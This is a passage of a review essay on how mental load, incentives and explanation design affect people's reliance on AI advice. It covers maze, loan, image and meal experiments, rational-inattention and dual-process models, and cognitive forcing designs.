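| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 64.2% |

Faulty warnings did a great deal of harm, but neither interruptions nor complexity made it significantly worse. Interrupted students obeyed fewer false alarms, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). In most cases the students were doing a single task, so the experiment counts against the older view that people over-rely on automation only when they are doing several tasks at once.

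The experiment is weaker evidence that load doesn't matter. Even without warnings, students missed about as many errors in complex cases as in simple ones, so the complex cases may not have strained them much more. With faulty warnings, nearly four in five students missed the error in the simple cases, which left little room for load to raise the figure. The interruption was also brief, and students could return to the drug information afterwards. Those who never opened it were not interrupted at all.

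A later analysis of the same experiment found that students who missed errors had experienced less mental load than those who didn't. The most likely reason is that checking takes effort, so students who relied on the software had less to do. A researcher who expected load to cause overreliance could easily misread this result as evidence that load protects against it.

### Hard decisions

Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, used EEG to measure how hard each decision was for the person making it. They analysed data from 34 people who identified objects in blurred and distorted images, choosing from four options. People had six seconds to answer alone and another six to answer again after seeing an AI's choice. In half the experiment, the AI's choice came with a heat map of the image regions that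 had influenced it. The AI was right on 80 per cent of the images.

The researchers avoided asking people to rate the difficulty of each image because that would have given them a second task. Instead, they compared two brain rhythms:

workload = theta power at the front of the head / alpha power towards the back

Theta waves (4 to 7 cycles per second) tend to strengthen as a task gets harder, and alpha waves (8 to 12) tend to weaken, so the ratio of theta to alpha rises with workload. An algorithm then sorted each person's decisions into high and low workload. The result matched the researchers' labels for 79 per cent of the easy and hard images. Some mismatch is expected, since an image that is hard for one person may be easy for another.

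When the AI was wrong, the odds that people kept their own answer were about a tenth as high on high-workload images as on low-workload ones. When the AI was right, they were no more likely to switch to its answer. Greater willingness to accept advice doesn't explain this by itself, because people would then have accepted more correct advice too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people became more willing to switch but erratic about when to do it. People and the AI together were more accurate than either alone when workload was low, but when it was high, people would have scored better by accepting every recommendation.

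Part of the fall in self-reliance may come from how the researchers counted cases. With four options, a person and the AI can give different wrong answers. When this happened, the researchers counted it as overreliance if the person switched to the AI's answer, but left the case out if the person kept their own. This makes self-reliance look lower on hard images, where people's first answers are wrong more often.

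Suppose someone switches to wrong advice 30 per cent of the time, however hard the image is. In ten cases where the first answer was right, this person keeps it seven times, so relative self-reliance is 70 per cent. If we add twenty cases where the first answer was also wrong, the person switches in six, which count as overreliance, and the other fourteen are left out of the calculation. Relative self-reliance drops to 7/16, or 44 per cent, although the person's behaviour hasn't changed. The drop that Zhang and colleagues found is probably too large for this effect to explain all of it, but the true change was likely smaller than the odds suggest.

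The heat maps had no significant effect at either level of workload. This is weak evidence about whether people used them, because a heat map often highlights a sensible part of the image even when the AI has misidentified it. For example, a person can study the highlighted outline of a chair for six seconds and learn only that the AI used that part of the image.

A hard image takes up attention and also deprives people of the evidence they need to judge the AI's advice. Someone who can't tell whether a shape is a bird or a boat has no answer of their own to compare with the AI's answer of "boat". In contrast, the longer mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) took more effort, but people could still find the correct path.

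Other studies have found conflicting effects of difficulty on reliance. In three experiments in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, people relied more on an algorithm's advice when questions were difficult, even after the researchers accounted for the quality of the advice. But in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people steering simulated ships away from collisions followed an automated aid less on difficult problems. The aid was less reliable on those problems, so people trusted it less. It therefore matters whether a problem is hard only for the person or also for the machine. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the AI was about equally accurate on hard and easy images, so people did not have this reason to rely on it less when images were hard.

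A difficult task can lead people to look for explanations. When Tatasciore and colleagues let students choose a display for each mission, the students chose the fuller one 41 per cent of the time, and more often when the mission seemed difficult. But having the choice did not help them use the advice more accurately.

### When the explanation adds to the load

An explanation can take up the attention that people need to notice something wrong. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported experiments in which people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple statistical model. Some people could see how the model calculated a price from a flat's size, number of bathrooms and other facts, while others saw only the price. Those who saw the calculation were better at predicting the model's prices, at least when it used just two facts about each flat. But they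 were worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake, such as an inflated price for a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

The researchers suggested that the extra numbers overloaded people. This is plausible, and one of Chen and colleagues' participants described something similar, scanning coloured words instead of reading the biography. People might also have been less critical of a model they could follow. Either way, these people had not ignored the explanation, since they understood the model better than the others did.

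*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* argues that an explanation must reduce mental load to reduce people's bias towards automated advice. The vehicle experiments suggest that this isn't enough, because people must also use some of the effort they save to check the advice. When the fuller display set out the calculations for them, people rated their workload lower but caught no more of the wrong advice.

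How hard an explanation is to understand may also poorly predict how much mental load it imposes. In Cau and Spano's experiment, 288 people each judged eight loan applications. Some had no AI help, some saw an AI's prediction with its confidence and overall accuracy, and others also saw one of four kinds of explanation. People found counterfactuals (what would have changed the decision) less understandable. But counterfactuals raised people's overall accuracy, and when the AI was right, they increased reliance on it and reduced mental load.

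The counterfactual's benefit appeared only for right advice, which hints that people used its content. If they had treated it only as a sign that the AI had a reason, they should have relied more on wrong advice too. But with only eight decisions per person, the study could easily have missed an effect on wrong advice. Lower load could also mean that people accepted the AI's answer sooner.

### Advice that becomes tiring to consider

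People can also avoid the effort of weighing advice by rejecting it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Sangseok You and colleagues that people took less algorithmic advice when it was harder to process. It also describes a field study of radiologists in which two of three departments found the AI's input so demanding that they stopped using it in their final judgments.

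Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether people stay more receptive to an AI that sometimes gives no recommendation. They had 455 people make eight decisions about matters such as debts and retirement savings. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. People chose an option, usually read the AI's recommendation with an explanation, and could then change their choice.

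One group received AI advice on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four. The researchers told the second group that the AI would give advice when it seemed likely to help, but they chose the two decisions without advice at random. The last two decisions were the same for everyone, and the AI always recommended a good option.

| How people saw their own financial skill | Took the final advice, AI always advised | Took the final advice, AI sometimes silent | Mental burden (1–5), AI always advised | Mental burden (1–5), AI sometimes silent |
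|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Occasional silence from the AI made people who considered themselves skilled more willing to take its later advice. Everyone else became slightly less willing, but that change could easily be due to chance, and their sense of burden didn't change. People's belief in their own skill predicted how they responded to the silences, but their actual accuracy on the decisions did not.

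The silence seems to have prevented a decline in how often people accepted advice. Among people who considered themselves skilled, and counting only decisions they had first got wrong, those with constant advice accepted 57 per cent of it early on and 41 per cent later, though this decline is uncertain (p = 0.08). Acceptance rose from 61 to 67 per cent among those who experienced silences. All the advice was sound, so bad advice can't have put the first group off. They were underrelying on it, since their own answers were wrong.

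It is less clear whether mental burden caused the difference. Wolczynski and colleagues estimate that reduced burden raised acceptance among self-rated experts by 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of about 15. Three questions can measure burden only roughly, but most of the difference remains unexplained. People also answered those questions after making all their decisions, so someone who had just accepted two recommendations without much argument may have remembered the whole session as less tiring.

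### Which answer people fall back on

Load can therefore lead to underreliance as well as overreliance. A clerk can save effort by accepting the AI's answer or by keeping their own, so a prediction that people use shortcuts when they are busy also needs to include which shortcut they will use.

The effect of mental load depends partly on whether people answer before seeing the advice. On the dual-process account, those who answer first should tend to keep their own answer under load. But participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment answered first, and they gave up right answers much more readily on hard images. The account can explain this if a first answer serves as a default only to the extent that the person believes it. Someone who could barely make out an image has only a guess to fall back on. The self-rated experts in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment presumably trusted their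 first answers more, and they became less inclined to give them up.

This suggests that a hard problem should push people towards the AI's answer, because it weakens their own from the start. A telephone call that comes after the clerk has reached a firm view should push the clerk towards keeping it, because the call takes up working memory needed to reconsider. If the call comes before the clerk has looked at the file, the clerk may have no answer except the AI's recommendation. An experimenter could test this by recording how sure people are of their first answer, then giving some of them digits to remember while they read the AI's advice.

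*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* also suggests that busy operators may stop tracking how well a system performs and rely on their earlier opinion of it. The paper's experiment gave people only one task, so this idea remains to be tested. If it is right, a clerk who came to trust the AI during a quiet month could keep accepting its advice through a busy one, even after it had started making mistakes. A colleague who saw the AI fail early on could likewise keep overruling it after the bank had fixed the problem.

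Averages can hide opposite reactions like these. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of the participants rated their own skill highly. When the AI was sometimes silent, acceptance was 15 points higher in this group and 5 points lower among everyone else. Because the second group was about three times as large, the two differences almost exactly cancel out in the overall average. A bank that tracked only its clerks' overall acceptance rate would conclude that the silences had made no difference.

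## When skipping the explanation is a reasonable saving

Busy people may skip an explanation because reading it isn't worth their time. In this alternative to the dual-process account, people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the likely benefit. They check less under mental load because checking takes more effort or is less useful.

### What a check is worth

A simple rule describes the trade-off. A check pays when

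p × d × L > v × t

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that checking reveals the error, and L is the gain from correcting it. On the other side, v is the value of a second of the person's time and t is the number of seconds the check takes.

Suppose the clerk's system is wrong a quarter of the time, a check reveals 60 per cent of its errors, and correcting one is worth $1. On average, a check is worth 0.25 × 0.6 × $1 = $0.15. If it takes 20 seconds and the clerk's time is worth half a cent a second, it costs $0.10, so the clerk should check. If a queue forms and each second becomes worth one cent, the check costs $0.20 and the clerk should skip it. An explanation that points to the right line of the file might cut the check to 8 seconds. The check would then cost $0.08, so it would be worth doing even with the queue.

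Time pressure raises the value of each second (v), while mental load can change both the time a check takes (t) and the share of errors it catches (d). A clerk with a customer on the phone might need 30 seconds for the same check and notice only 30 per cent of errors. Even at half a cent a second, the check would cost $0.15 and be worth only $0.075.

The rule also gives hurried people a reason to rely on cues. If the confidence scores are accurate, a check is worth about 5 cents when the screen shows 91 per cent and 24 cents when it shows 60. At a quarter of a cent a second, a 20-second check costs 5 cents, so the clerk should check both pieces of advice. At half a cent a second, the check costs 10 cents, so only the low-confidence advice is worth checking. Load then makes the clerk rely more on the confidence score, as dual-process theorists predict, but doing so is a sensible choice.

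The rule leaves out the risk that a check leads the clerk to overrule sound advice. The result also depends on whose gain L measures. An applicant who is wrongly rejected may lose a home while the clerk loses nothing, so saving effort can make sense for the clerk even when it harms the applicant.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a similar rule for choosing between accepting the AI's answer and solving the problem alone. A rational person accepts when

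AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort / (reward + penalty)

Suppose a right answer earns $1, a wrong one loses $1, and solving the problem takes effort worth 20 cents. That effort is equivalent to 0.20/2 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points of accuracy. Someone who would be right 80 per cent of the time alone should therefore accept the answer of an AI they know is right only 75 per cent of the time, because the extra 5 points of accuracy aren't worth the effort.

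### Mazes with the path drawn in

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the cost-benefit account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four possible exits from a maze was the true one. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. The researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was or, in the main part of each study, whether their own answers were right.

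The usual explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path carefully could catch the error.

| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Effect on following wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size (10×10, 25×25 or 50×50); highlighted path or no explanation | The path reduced it in the largest mazes, with no clear effect in the others |
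| 2 | 340, half of them from study 1 | Highlighted path or written directions | Lower with the highlighted path in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286, all but 31 from studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the path made an error | Lowest, at zero, with the most obvious errors |
| 4 | 114 | 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze; highlighted path or no explanation | Lower with the larger reward, and lower with the path |
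| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up for an explanation | Not the outcome of interest |

The first study shows why an explanation might help in one task but not another. A person can solve a small maze about as quickly as they can check a path through it, so seeing the path saves almost no time. In a 50×50 maze, following a path takes far less effort than searching for one. People who saw the path in these larger mazes were also more accurate overall, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of everything the AI suggested.

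In the second study, the written directions were lists such as "left, up, right", which people had to trace through the maze one step at a time. People who read them followed about as many wrong suggestions as people who saw no explanation. This counts against the idea that people accept advice just because it comes with an explanation, since in that case the directions should have increased overreliance.

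In the third study, the researchers made the AI's errors easier to see. In one version, the path stopped at the wall it should not have crossed. In another, it continued beyond the wall in blue, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as evidence that people rarely follow advice they know to be wrong. But once people had learned what blue meant, the colour let them reject a suggestion at a glance, without tracing the path.

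The fifth study measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. People chose between solving mazes with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving them with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the smaller payment until people had no preference between the two. In medium mazes, people gave up about 19 credits (just under two cents) more for a highlighted path than for written directions. They also gave up more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones.

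These studies are good evidence that people's use of explanations depends on the effort involved. They are weaker evidence about mental load, since no participant had a deadline or a second task. The mazes also suited the theory unusually well because the explanation exposed every error the AI made, whereas a language model can write a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

### Answers that people can verify

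Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help people make decisions only as far as they make the AI's answer easier to verify, so showing how the AI reached its answer isn't enough. They compare the highlighted path to a certificate in computer science, a proposed solution that a computer can check quickly even when finding one would take a very long time.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether people with the AI did better than either alone. In 21 results, the explanation did not allow verification and the combination did not do better. In three more, including two from Bansal and colleagues, the combination did better, but it also did so without explanations. In the other five, the explanation allowed verification and the combination did better. The pattern is strong, but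 Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and someone who already knows that an explanation helped may be more likely to decide that it did.

The same kind of display can let a person verify an AI's answer in one task and be useless for that in another. If a person asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source can settle the question. If the question is whether a film review is positive, highlighted praise for the special effects isn't enough, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. If an AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, the person can see that it is wrong but still has to find the right exit. If the task were to find the exit with the shortest route, a valid path to one exit would not show that the others were further away.

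People can still benefit from an explanation that doesn't let them verify the answer, as they did from the similar cases in the think-aloud experiment by Chen, Liao and colleagues. Fok and Weld allow for this when an explanation reveals a glaring fault in the AI, as those cases sometimes did. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) adds that people need some prior idea of how explanations relate to right answers. Without it, reading the explanation gives them no reason to change their decision, so d in the rule is zero and even a one-second check wastes time.

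Fok and Weld also object to the usual way of counting overreliance. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files and the AI recommends approving both, but one repays and the other defaults. By the usual count, the clerk should have followed the first recommendation and rejected the second, even though the files were the same. Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded* reliance and prefer *strategy-graded* reliance, which treats reliance as appropriate when people defer to whichever they should expect to do better, the AI or themselves. Under this standard, following wrong advice can be the right decision. Experiments that count only outcomes can't distinguish a bad choice from a good one that turned out badly.

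### Putting a price on attention

Economists have a general theory of this trade-off called *rational inattention*, which grew out of work by Christopher Sims in 2003. In a review of the field, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, describe people who can learn anything they like but must pay for it in mental effort. They choose what to learn so as to maximise

expected payoff − λ × information

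Information here means the average reduction in the person's uncertainty, and λ measures how hard each unit of it is to get. The theory predicts that people make random mistakes and that their choices follow the facts more closely when the stakes rise or information becomes easier to get.

The price also determines when people stop looking. Take a yes-or-no decision in which a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. In the standard version of the theory, a person gathers information until they are sure enough of one answer, and that level of certainty is

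e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ))

Someone who is already more certain than this doesn't check at all. The table applies the formula to a person using an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, and assumes that load doubles λ from 0.5 to 1.

| | No load (λ = 0.5) | Load (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty at which the person stops checking | 88% | 73% |
| Right decisions without the AI, starting with no opinion | 88% | 73% |
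| Right decisions with the AI | 88% | 80% |
| Right advice accepted | 98% | 100% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 53% | 100% |

Without load, the AI's advice makes the person 80 per cent sure of the answer. That isn't sure enough to skip checking, so they check and catch nearly half of the AI's errors. Under load, attention is scarcer, so 80 per cent is enough and they accept all the advice. Their overreliance rises to 100 per cent and they no longer distinguish right advice from wrong, but they have made the best use of their attention. An experiment that found this pattern would therefore not show that load had made people irrational, even though the dual-process account predicts something very similar.

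*Beyond the Black Box*, by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, builds a model of this kind for explanations. The machine in the model is either always right or no better than a coin toss, and the person doesn't know which. The explanation gives a hint about which it is, and the "level of explainability" is how reliable that hint is.

A weak hint saves effort without changing accuracy or reliance, because the person starts out better informed, checks less and ends up just as certain. With a stronger hint, people decide correctly more often and follow wrong advice less often, but they also reject correct advice more often. A machine that guesses is right half the time, so someone who learns to distrust it will reject some correct answers.

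The model also predicts that better explanations can increase the burden on people who are short of time, have a complex task and doubt the machine. This is because an explanation that exposes a bad machine leaves them to solve the problem themselves. For example, a clerk who would have accepted a rejection now has a reason to open the file. The model assumes that taking in the hint requires no effort, so reading a real explanation would add to the burden.

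According to *Beyond the Black Box*, explanations have a larger relative effect on people whose mental capacity is more limited. This result depends on the explanation taking no effort to use. Dual-process theorists would also expect an explanation that a busy person can read at a glance to matter, because they would call it a cue. The paper's model doesn't cover explanations that take a paragraph of careful reading, so its result may not contradict the dual-process prediction that people under load stop responding to an explanation's content.

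In an earlier model, *Human and machine* (2020), the same researchers treat time pressure and multitasking as examples of tight cognitive limits. They found that a machine's input always improves overall accuracy, though they note in the published version that certain errors may become more common.

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) show in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that the reassuring part of this result holds whenever there are only two possible states of the world, but can fail with three. In their example, a clinician must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 points for the 10 per cent of patients with a severe condition and 1 point for the 30 per cent at low risk, but does 3 points of harm to the other 60 per cent.

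Without AI, the clinician runs tests. The resulting decisions are worth 0.364 points per patient on average, and subtracting 0.244 for the tests leaves 0.120. Now suppose an AI identifies every severe case perfectly. The clinician treats those patients and stops testing, because finding the low-risk patients is no longer worth the effort. Everyone else goes untreated, so the low-risk patients lose a treatment that would have helped them. The decisions are worth only 0.300, about 18 per cent less, but with no tests to subtract, the clinician's net score rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

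In this example, the AI is never wrong about who is severely ill and the clinician makes no reasoning error. Chen, Lin and Huang also show that making AI advice easier to interpret can lower the quality of decisions, because it can discourage people from investigating further. Whether skipping the explanation is reasonable depends on whether the clinician's effort or the patients' health matters more, and the theory of rational inattention doesn't settle that.

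### A formula for two systems

Economists have also turned the two-system idea into a formula. In the model by Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, the deliberate system makes the decision with probability α and always picks the best option. The rest of the time, the quick system picks at random, with more attractive options more likely:

chance of choosing an option = (1 − α) × (its attractiveness / total attractiveness) + α × (1 if it is the best option, 0 if not)

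Suppose the file shows that the AI's rejection is a mistake, so overruling it is best, but the clerk's quick system accepts the rejection four times out of five. If α is 0.5, the chance that the clerk overrules the AI is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 60 per cent. If load lowers α to 0.2, the chance falls to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 36 per cent. The model puts the popular version of the dual-process account into numbers, though Masatlioglu and Vu did not write it for AI advice.

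In the two-system formula, a larger prize makes no difference if α and the quick system stay the same. The deliberate system only ranks the options, and it ranks them in the same order whether the prize is 1 cent or 50 cents. In rational inattention, a larger prize makes information more valuable. The fourth maze study therefore fits the two-system formula only if a larger prize also raises α.

Masatlioglu and Vu offer a second interpretation of their model that makes this plausible. The quick system searches for the option that is easiest to choose, and the deliberate system intervenes when the result isn't good enough. The amount of improvement required determines α. If more improvement is required when more is at stake, the two accounts become more similar.

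They also point out that the same formula could describe someone who follows an objective recommendation with probability α and otherwise chooses by the random rule. In that reading, following the recommendation takes the place of deliberate thought. We can't tell from how often people accept advice which description is right.

### Stakes, easier checks and load

People check explanations more when they have more to gain, as the cost-benefit account predicts. Dual-process theorists expect this too, because motivation affects which kind of processing people use. It would be more informative to find that people don't check more when the stakes are higher, because that would count against the idea that they weigh the effort of checking against its benefits.

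The results are mixed. The larger reward in the maze study reduced overreliance, as did pay combined with feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment. *Raising the Stakes* predicted the same effect from higher stakes, but its participants took longer and followed wrong advice no less often. The cost-benefit account could explain this lack of improvement if extra effort helps only when people can find the errors, but then people who can't find them should also see little point in spending longer.

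The effect of the reward was also surprisingly small. In the fourth maze study, raising the reward fiftyfold had less than half the estimated effect of showing the path. If money had been people's only reason to be accurate, an increase that large should have outweighed most differences in effort. Participants probably also wanted to do the job properly or enjoyed the mazes, so their total incentive to be accurate rose by much less than fiftyfold.

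People can respond to incentives without checking any better. Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. Some earned 6 pence for each right answer. Others earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they chose to identify the picture themselves. A third group could earn a 6-pence bonus for identifying it themselves, but only when the AI wasn't confident.

People accepted the AI's answer on 51 per cent of pictures without a bonus, 13 per cent with the flat bonus and 20 per cent with the targeted one. Accuracy barely changed, at 64, 63 and 65 per cent respectively. The researchers report these differences in accuracy as significant after weighting participants by the precision of their results, but an ordinary comparison of groups of 60 would not distinguish them from chance. Many people in the flat-bonus group pressed the button to solve the picture and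 then entered the AI's answer. Some said they did so for the money, since the bonus paid them for appearing to work independently.

Making checks easier doesn't separate the two accounts well either. Cost-benefit theorists expect people to use an easier explanation because it saves effort, and dual-process theorists expect the same because it needs less working memory. A better test would keep the explanation the same and vary the benefit of checking it. An experimenter could tell half the participants that the AI is wrong in one case in four and the other half that it is wrong in one case in fifty. If people weigh effort against benefit, the first group should read the explanation much more often. If they react only to its length or fluency, both groups should treat it the same way.

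Load offers the clearest test if stakes stay fixed, but the experimenter has to measure how much more effortful load makes checking. Otherwise, a cost-benefit theorist can explain any drop in checking by saying that the effort must have increased. The bidding procedure from the fifth maze study could measure this. Suppose people would give up 5 cents to avoid a check when they have nothing else to do and 10 cents when they are remembering digits. If a check is still worth 15 cents under load, people who weigh effort against benefit should still make it. If they stop, load has done more than make checking more effortful.

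The experimenter would also have to make some people check while they remember the digits and count the errors they catch, because load may make checking less useful as well as more tiring. Another approach would be to let people pause the memory task without penalty. Someone who had been skipping checks to save effort should then pause whenever a check was worthwhile, while someone who never noticed a problem with the advice would have no reason to pause.

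Nobody can estimate p, d and L before every decision, because the estimate could take longer than the check. People need a quick habit for deciding when to look closer, such as checking whenever confidence is below 70 per cent. Cost-benefit theorists can say which habits are worth having, while dual-process theorists can explain how people carry them out and when those habits fail. They still disagree about whether people change their habits when the costs and benefits change.

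### Mistakes by the person's own standards

Sometimes people avoid an explanation for reasons other than time. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as loan officers for real loans of $10,000 and gave them an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations showed that the AI had marked down women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it, even though its advice was the most profitable.

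According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80 per cent of participants chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45 per cent chose to see explanations. In one version of the study, people whose bonus depended on repayment were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people without that incentive. The gap almost disappeared when the explanations contained arbitrary details instead of race and gender. These people seem to have avoided information that would have made them uncomfortable with the profitable choice. Skipping the explanation may be morally wrong, but it made sense given their interests, because reading it could have left them with either less money or a guilty conscience.

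Other people misjudge when a check is worthwhile. A chatbot's warm tone doesn't make its answers more accurate, so it shouldn't affect the decision to check them. But in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm, although 87 per cent of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once. Unless they had some reason to think that friendly systems are more reliable, they lost accuracy without gaining anything in return.

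Chan found a subtler mistake in a second experiment. An AI had labelled a loan "high risk", possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because if it showed that the gap was the reason, the label was probably wrong.

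Participants offered 25.6 per cent less for the explanation after learning this, apparently because they thought they already knew enough. When the experimenter guided them through the logic, they offered 23.7 per cent more, so by their own later judgment they had undervalued it. The rule can't prevent this kind of mistake, because people have to use their own estimate of d. The clerk who knows that some teachers go unpaid in summer may likewise feel little need to read the AI's reasons. But that clerk has the most to gain from reading them, because only someone who knows how the school pays its staff can spot the error from the phrase "irregular income".

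## Designs that make people think before accepting

If people misjudge when an explanation is worth reading, a designer can take part of that choice away from them. *Cognitive forcing* does this by holding back the advice, asking for the person's own answer first, or making them answer a question before they can accept the advice. Its supporters assume that people could catch more of an AI's mistakes if they couldn't accept its answer immediately.

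### From the clinic to the screen

The idea comes from medicine. Doctors often miss a diagnosis they know well because they settle too early on another one. As *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* explains, the diagnoses a doctor has in mind determine which questions they ask, so one they don't think of at first is hard to recover later. A checklist brings up possibilities the doctor may not have considered, and a diagnostic time-out is a planned pause to ask whether the current diagnosis is right.

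Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, proposed such strategies in 2003. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* gives an example of a time-out. If a patient treated for asthma hasn't improved as expected, the doctor should ask whether the patient has asthma at all before adding another drug. The lack of improvement triggers the time-out, so it doesn't depend on the doctor feeling unsure.

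The medical evidence is mixed. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, a mnemonic checklist improved medical students' diagnoses in case scenarios, but Sherbino found that training students in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors in computer-based cases. Trained students still have to remember to stop and reconsider, which is hardest when the diagnosis seems obvious, but software can interrupt them so that they don't have to remember.

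The designs for AI advice act on different steps of the judgment.

| Design | What the person does | Step it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer first | Decides before the advice appears | Forms an independent first impression that can conflict with the advice |
| Enforced wait | Looks at the case until the advice arrives | Gives a first impression time to form |
| Advice on request | Clicks to see the advice | Leaves the person to start alone, and to read only from curiosity or doubt |
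| Partial explanation | Works out the missing part | Makes it harder to accept the reasons without working through them |
| Question about the advice | Names an assumption or considers an alternative | Prompts the person to notice a problem |

None of them supplies knowledge that the person lacks.

### A button, a first answer and a thirty-second wait

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test of cognitive forcing with AI, reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. People chose from about ten options for each part of the decision. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, suggested four replacements, and explained each by its carbohydrate saving and flavour match. On a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise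 the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested removing one that had little.

Some designs showed the advice and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs required people to click a button to see the advice, to answer first and then revise, or to wait 30 seconds while the screen said that the AI was processing the image. Another design had no AI. Each person tried two designs, with 12 scored meals in each.

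| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice: followed it on what to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| Wrong advice: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals: removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All meals: best removal and best replacement | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, people were less accurate than they were without the AI, and the forcing designs recovered a little less than half of that loss. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which works best.

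Over all the meals, people did no better with forcing than with ordinary explanations. A gain of 19 points on the quarter of meals with wrong advice should have raised the overall share of correct removals by nearly five points, but it rose by one point. People must therefore have done slightly worse when the advice was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72 to 67 per cent.

Forcing seems to have made people somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than just more distrustful of the AI. If it had only made some people ignore the AI and answer as if alone, nearly half of them would have had to do so to produce the gain on wrong advice, and correct removals on right advice would then have fallen to about 57 per cent. This estimate is rough because it combines rounded averages from separate analyses.

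It is less clear whether people used the explanations. Someone who has already noticed a bread roll in the photograph can reject a suggestion to remove the tomatoes without reading the explanation about flavour. Everyone who saw advice could also see an explanation. A group given only the recommendation would have helped to show whether forcing made people study the explanation or just the photograph. Buçinca and colleagues also did not measure processing directly. In Gajos and Mamykina's later experiment, asking people for an initial answer did not help them learn from the explanation, which suggests that the photograph mattered more.

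Nobody in the meal experiment had a deadline or a second task, so it can't show whether forcing works under load.

### Better decisions and worse ratings

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They rated the forcing designs slightly lower on trust and on wanting to use the system, but these differences were not significant. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who liked and trusted their system less did better when its advice was wrong. They describe this as a trade-off between how acceptable a design is and how well it works.

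The correlation may have another cause. People who catch the AI making mistakes have a good reason to trust it less, whichever design they use. People also rated the task about equally difficult with forcing (2.84) and with ordinary explanations (2.86), so if forcing works by making them think much harder, they didn't report it.

People's dislike of these designs still matters when they can choose their tools. A researcher interviewed in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in medicine or law to accept some extra effort, but says consumers usually abandon demanding systems even when the effort improves their decisions.

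### Who benefits

Cognitive forcing can stop people from accepting advice immediately, but it can't make them want to think about it. Buçinca and colleagues therefore split participants into two groups at the median score on a four-question measure of need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

| When the advice was wrong | High need: ordinary | High need: forcing | Low need: ordinary | Low need: forcing |
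|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it on what to remove | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Best removal and best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

The researchers conclude that forcing mostly helped people who already enjoy thinking, and they worry that it could widen the gap between them and people who enjoy it less. The evidence for this is modest. Both groups became much better at removing the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points. The difference is clearer for the complete decision, where only the group that enjoys thinking more improved significantly. But an improvement can be significant in one group and not the other even when it is about the same size in both.

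People with a high need for cognition benefited more from the forcing designs but also liked them less. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 with these designs, while trust in the low-need group stayed at 3.93. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people with a low need for cognition might therefore accept stricter designs.

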